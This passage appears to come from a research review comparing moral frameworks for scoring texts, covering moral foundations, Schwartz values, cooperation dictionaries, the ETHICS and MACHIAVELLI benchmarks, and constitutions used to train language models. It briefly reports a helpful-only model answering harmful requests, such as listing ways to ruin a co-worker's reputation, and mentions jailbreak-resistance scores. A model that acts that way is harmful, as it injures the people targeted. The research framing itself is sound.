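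The choices were also noisy, or at least far from people's preferences, which they matched 57.8% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. If the principles had nothing in common except this weak link to human preferences, the choices made under any two of them would correlate at only about (2 × 0.578 − 1)² = 0.02. The groups must therefore reflect something else, perhaps the meaning of the principles or the biases of the one model that applied them all.

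There is better evidence that many principles are redundant. Kyrychenko and colleagues reduced the 58 Anthropic principles to 15 by dropping those that duplicated others or were loosely connected to the rest. They fine-tuned one model with the full list and another with the short one. The model with 15 principles scored higher (0.68 against 0.58) on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and about the same on refusing misuse (0.69 against 0.70). But they didn't try 15 principles picked at random, which might have worked just as well.

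The study has no moral foundations score, ethical theory or list of virtues, and its texts are replies to users. It does show that correlations between principles are easy to calculate, and a team could repeat the procedure with web pages and a current model.

### Moral foundations and Schwartz's values

*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) treats moral foundations and Schwartz's values as different constructs, but the two lists have obvious counterparts, such as care and benevolence. Texts labeled under both theories would show how closely these counterparts match, but Chen and colleagues tested their prompts on separate datasets for each theory.

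In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) labelled the same texts with both moral foundations and Schwartz values. GPT-4o wrote stories in which a moral dilemma gets worse over five steps, with two possible actions at each step. The team kept 3,302 stories, which contain 33,020 actions. Three other language models each gave every action one label of each kind. The team used any label that at least two models chose, and people decided the rest.

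The totals alone limit how well the two sets of labels can match. For example, 12,489 actions are labeled care, but only 8,709 are labeled benevolence. Even if every action labeled benevolence were also labeled care, the other 3,780 care actions (30%) would have a different Schwartz value.

| Moral foundation | Actions | Nearest Schwartz value | Actions | Minimum mismatch in the larger category |
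|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 12,489 | Benevolence | 8,709 | 30% |
| Fairness | 5,266 | Universalism | 3,225 | 39% |
| Authority | 2,418 | Conformity | 4,714 | 49% |
| Liberty | 6,571 | Self-direction | 2,109 | 68% |

The real mismatch is probably larger, since these figures assume the greatest possible overlap. However, the labelling rules caused some of it. Each action could have only one label per theory, and the two actions at a step needed different labels, so if both would protect someone, only one could be labelled care. Labels also differed between models, particularly for liberty, security and power.

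These totals show that renaming one theory's labels doesn't convert them into the other's. We can't tell from the totals whether the two theories would rank documents alike, because each label identifies the main value behind an action and isn't a graded score.

### A dictionary of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues developed Morality-as-Cooperation, which derives morality from game theory. It lists seven kinds of cooperation and a type of morality for each: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect for superiors, fairness and property rights. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* points out that moral foundations theory has no separate foundation for kin, reciprocity, bravery or property, while Morality-as-Cooperation leaves out disgust, which underlies the purity foundation. Only the loyalty, authority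 and fairness foundations have clear counterparts in Morality-as-Cooperation.

In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary for this theory from crowd annotations, much as Hopp's team had built the eMFD for moral foundations. They compared it with older dictionaries, including the eMFD, in ten validation analyses that covered news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media and films. The new dictionary did better in most analyses. The team included Curry and Hopp, so someone on it had a stake in each theory's dictionary.

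As with the moral foundations instruments, success in validation tests doesn't show that two dictionaries rank documents alike. Suppose that the test is to predict how often people share a news story. If one dictionary's score correlates with sharing at r₁ and another's at r₂, then the correlation between the two scores can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

For correlations of 0.3 and 0.2, this range runs from -0.87 to 0.99. The two dictionaries could rank the stories in nearly the same order or in nearly the opposite order. The result rules out only an identical order, because identical rankings predict any outcome equally well.

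A direct test would correlate the two dictionaries' scores for loyalty, authority and fairness on the same documents. The standard for agreement shouldn't be too high, since Stecker and Hopp found that the eMFD's scores were unrelated even to those from the other word-count dictionaries for moral foundations.

Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, provide indirect evidence from texts that have both kinds of score. They trained a classifier to detect moral foundations and gave it the text's seven eMACD scores as additional input. They also trained a version without those scores and compared the two by F1:

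| Texts | With eMACD scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of moral violations | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Debate arguments | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Rules of thumb for everyday life | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| News | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Tweets in four languages | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The cooperation scores therefore seem to contain information about moral foundations. The two sets of scores may still disagree, because a classifier can also use a negative relation or a relation between non-matching values. Each input was the strength of a value multiplied by the sentiment of the text, so some of the improvement may come from sentiment. The two largest gains were also on small datasets, with 132 descriptions and 320 arguments. Fu and Rizoiu add that no public dataset has human labels for the seven kinds of cooperation, which makes it hard to check whether the dictionary scores them correctly.

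### Ethical theories on the same texts

The parts of the ETHICS dataset use different scenarios, so a researcher could correlate only models' accuracy across the parts. That would measure whether models that are good at one task are also good at another.

Even the accuracies aren't directly comparable. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) explains that a model gets credit on justice and deontology only for answering all four questions in a group of similar examples correctly, and on virtue only for answering all five. Commonsense questions are scored one at a time. If a model were right 90% of the time on every question and its errors were unrelated, it would score 90% on commonsense morality, 66% on justice and deontology, and 59% on virtue.

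Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, used the dataset to test whether language models reduce all of ethics to one dimension of acceptability. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activity. If a model had only one dimension, a probe trained on one part of the dataset should also work on the others. This was only partly true in the six models they tested, which had 4 to 72 billion parameters. Deontology probes worked to some extent on virtue scenarios, but commonsense probes failed badly on justice scenarios.

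Xu and colleagues also found that the probes depended partly on surface features of each part's template, which weakens the evidence that the models represent the theories separately. A probe that had learned the format of the commonsense questions would fail on the justice questions whether or not the model distinguished the two kinds of ethics. A better test would use one format for all five theories.

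*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games in which each action has expert labels for rule violations, loss of well-being (disutility) and the pursuit of power. The rule violations include deception, stealing, spying and trespassing. Correlating the violation labels with the disutility labels would compare a deontological score with a consequentialist one on the same texts.

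Such a correlation would be partly built in, because the list of violations includes killing and physical harm, which also reduce well-being. It would be more informative to leave those out and test whether spying and trespassing go with lower well-being, since a player could trespass to rescue someone.

### A blind test of four constitutions

The clearest published separation between frameworks comes from a quality check in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote four constitutions, each with ten articles, to train language models. Three draw on consequentialism, deontology and Aristotle's virtue ethics, respectively. The fourth, called Subordinate, is for an assistant that takes its goals from humans. It adapts Aristotle's account of the "natural slave", a person he thought fit only to carry out other people's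 purposes.

To check that the constitutions reflected their sources, the team removed the titles, preambles and philosophical framing, then gave the articles to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model rated each constitution from 0 to 10 on two rubrics, ten times over. The rubrics for consequentialism and deontology listed the main claims of each theory from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The average ratings were:

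| Constitution | Rubric | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | Virtue ethics | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| | Natural slavery | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Subordinate | Virtue ethics | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| | Natural slavery | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Consequentialist | Consequentialism | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| | Deontology | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Deontological | Consequentialism | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Deontology | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Both models separated the members of each pair by a wide margin. This is evidence of discriminant validity, since a judge that rated only on a general impression of quality would have given each constitution similar ratings on both rubrics.

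It is weak evidence about how the same rubrics would work on web pages, because the team wrote each constitution to express one theory as purely as possible. Most web pages express no theory, and those that do may mix several. A rubric that can tell a consequentialist manifesto from a deontological one could still be useless for telling two family blogs apart.

The judges may also have recognised the theories by name, unless the team removed the names along with the other labels. In the published versions, seven of the ten consequentialist articles contain the word "consequentialism" or "consequentialist", and three of the deontological ones contain a form of "deontological". The articles of the Subordinate constitution never mention slavery, so the first pair in the table is a fairer test. Its scores are slightly less extreme, perhaps partly because the Subordinate constitution includes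 an instruction to cultivate virtuous habits such as temperance.

Another problem is that these rubrics measure how strongly a text reflects a theory, which is different from both presence and approval as defined in earlier sections. A food bank appeal reflects no theory, so it would presumably score close to 0 for both consequentialism and deontology, but judges using either theory to assess it would probably approve of it. The blind test therefore can't predict approval scores, even when its own ratings are accurate.

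Finally, the ten repeats add little, because most of the ratings were identical every time and the test still has only four texts.

### Correlations across people and across documents

Psychologists have published many correlations between value scales, usually calculated across people. Some researchers now calculate them across language models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) compares five values that it derived for language models with Schwartz's ten. Social responsibility correlated with benevolence at 0.65, and rule-following with security at 0.62. Models that favoured risk-taking tended not to favour security (-0.78).

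Document scores may not show the same correlations. For example, a guide to avalanche safety for off-piste skiers could score high on both risk-taking and security, because the people who need safety advice are the ones taking risks. If a corpus had many such guides, the two scores could correlate positively.

The difference can also be in the opposite direction. In this invented example, three people each write two posts, one about a sick neighbour and one about a rigged exam. Each pair of numbers is a post's scores for care and fairness.

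| Writer | Post about the neighbour | Post about the exam | Writer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Ben | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Carla | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Across the three writers, care and fairness correlate perfectly, because anyone who writes with more feeling about one also does so about the other. Across the six posts, the correlation is negative, because a short post is usually about one thing, even though people can value both. Both scores average 1.5 across the posts. The products of the two scores' differences from that average add up to -13.5, and the squared differences add up to 15.5 for each score, so r = -13.5/15.5 = -0.87.

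A person's questionnaire score for a value may not even match how much they express that value in their own writing. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes a 2021 study that compared people's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the moral words in their Facebook posts. People who scored higher on care, fairness or purity used more words related to that value, but this was not true for authority or loyalty. A correlation between two questionnaires therefore can't substitute for a correlation between two document scores, even if both measure values with the same names.

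### The case for a common factor

Most frameworks condemn cruelty and deceit, though for different reasons. A consequentialist objects to a scam because of the victims' losses, and a deontologist objects because the scammer lied. If the frameworks agree on enough documents, their scores will share a factor.

The broadest evidence for a common moral core comes from anthropology. Curry and two colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for the seven kinds of behaviour in Morality-as-Cooperation, such as helping kin and returning favours. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, the records almost always mentioned these behaviours, and always described them as good. This makes it likely that frameworks from different traditions will approve of many of the same things, but it doesn't show what happens when two of the behaviours conflict, such as when someone must choose between helping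 a brother and being fair to a stranger.

Del Pinal and colleagues' evidence is closer to text scoring, because they used their constitutions to judge and rewrite responses. They started with a small model trained only to be helpful, which would answer harmful requests. Another model, Hermes 3, criticised those answers using one of the constitutions and then revised them. When the small model listed ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, Hermes 3 used the consequentialist constitution to criticise the advice for causing distress, reducing productivity and ignoring the victim's welfare. For each constitution, the team then fine-tuned a separate copy of the small model on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

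All four constitutions made the model safer on a standard test of harmful requests, even when the revised answers covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The test also covered weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. The model therefore rejected much the same material whether its constitution was about obeying humans or about an AI's own excellence.

Some of this agreement may come from Hermes 3, which wrote all the revisions and might have rejected harmful answers under almost any instructions. The team chose it because it had little safety training, which reduces this effect. A run with a constitution about an irrelevant topic, such as punctuation, would show how much of the agreement still comes from the model.

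Moral foundations are also linked to hate speech, which any approval score should penalise. Fu and Rizoiu trained their classifier to detect both, and its F1 for hate speech was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for a model fine-tuned without moral labels. The two systems differed in other ways, so the moral labels may not explain the whole gain.

Agreement about a few terrible documents can produce a noticeable correlation, just as mixing recipes with sermons did. If a share p of a corpus is vile, and two otherwise unrelated scores both put these documents d standard deviations below the others on average, the correlation is

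r = p(1 − p)d² / [1 + p(1 − p)d²]

If 5% of the documents are vile and two frameworks both score them 3 standard deviations below the rest (d = 3), the frameworks' scores will correlate at r = 0.30 even if they are otherwise unrelated. Two frameworks could therefore share a real factor that is only the ability to recognise abuse, scams and threats.

### The case against

The frameworks differ most on loyalty, obedience, purity and justified harm. For example, Del Pinal and colleagues wrote constitutions that take opposite sides on obedience. Under the Virtuous constitution, the assistant should judge every instruction, while under the Subordinate one it should treat obedience to lawful and reasonable commands as the proper use of its reason. A story that praises a clerk for carrying out a lawful order he thinks unwise would probably score high under the Subordinate constitution and low under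 the Virtuous one. Its presence score for authority would be high whichever constitution is right.

The consequentialist and deontological constitutions differ on harm done for a good cause. The deontological one forbids torture whatever the benefits, and forbids breaking a moral constraint even to stop other people from breaking it more often. A judge applying the consequentialist one evaluates acts by their outcomes, so it could approve of a character who tortures one prisoner to save a city. But that constitution also allows a version of consequentialism that condemns acts that break generally beneficial rules, so another judge applying it could condemn the same character.

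These differences also affected the trained models. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would endorse statements typical of each theory, such as a belief in following moral law even when breaking it would do less harm. The models tended to endorse statements that matched their own constitution. For example, a model with narrow consequentialist training agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones. This is the best evidence against a single factor, because the training prompts were the same for every constitution and were all either ordinary requests or requests that each constitution gave reasons to refuse. The models' answers to other questions still differed, even though the verdicts on harmful requests were similar.

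In the dilemmas that Wu and colleagues created, nine language models on average preferred care to loyalty in 81% of the conflicts between them, and fairness to loyalty in 83%. A framework that put loyalty first would give the opposite verdict in most of those cases. Authority and liberty were nearly even, at 53% to 47%, so slight differences in how a framework weighs them could change its verdict. The team designed the stories to set values against each other, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary text.

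The frameworks differ on purity partly because Morality-as-Cooperation doesn't cover it. A sermon on chastity or a religious guide to diet could score high on a moral foundations instrument and close to zero on a cooperation dictionary. The low score would reduce the correlation even though it wouldn't indicate disapproval.

Schwartz's theory also suggests more than one dimension. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* (2017) describes one axis that contrasts independence and openness to change with order and tradition, and another that contrasts concern for others with the pursuit of one's own success. A text's profile on these axes needs at least two numbers, though the theory describes what people value and may not describe documents. An approval score could still reduce both axes to one number, for example by giving higher scores to openness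 and concern for others. A framework that gave higher scores to tradition and concern for others would then agree with it on the second axis and disagree on the first.

Such conflicts weaken a common factor more when more documents raise them. In the example corpus, where 5% of the documents are vile, two scores correlate at 0.30. The correlation would fall to 0.12 if the frameworks took opposite sides on another 10% of documents, with one score typically 1.5 standard deviations above its level for uncontroversial documents and the other 1.5 below. This assumes that neither framework is consistently the more favourable. Nobody has measured how common either kind of document is in a general web corpus under all four frameworks.
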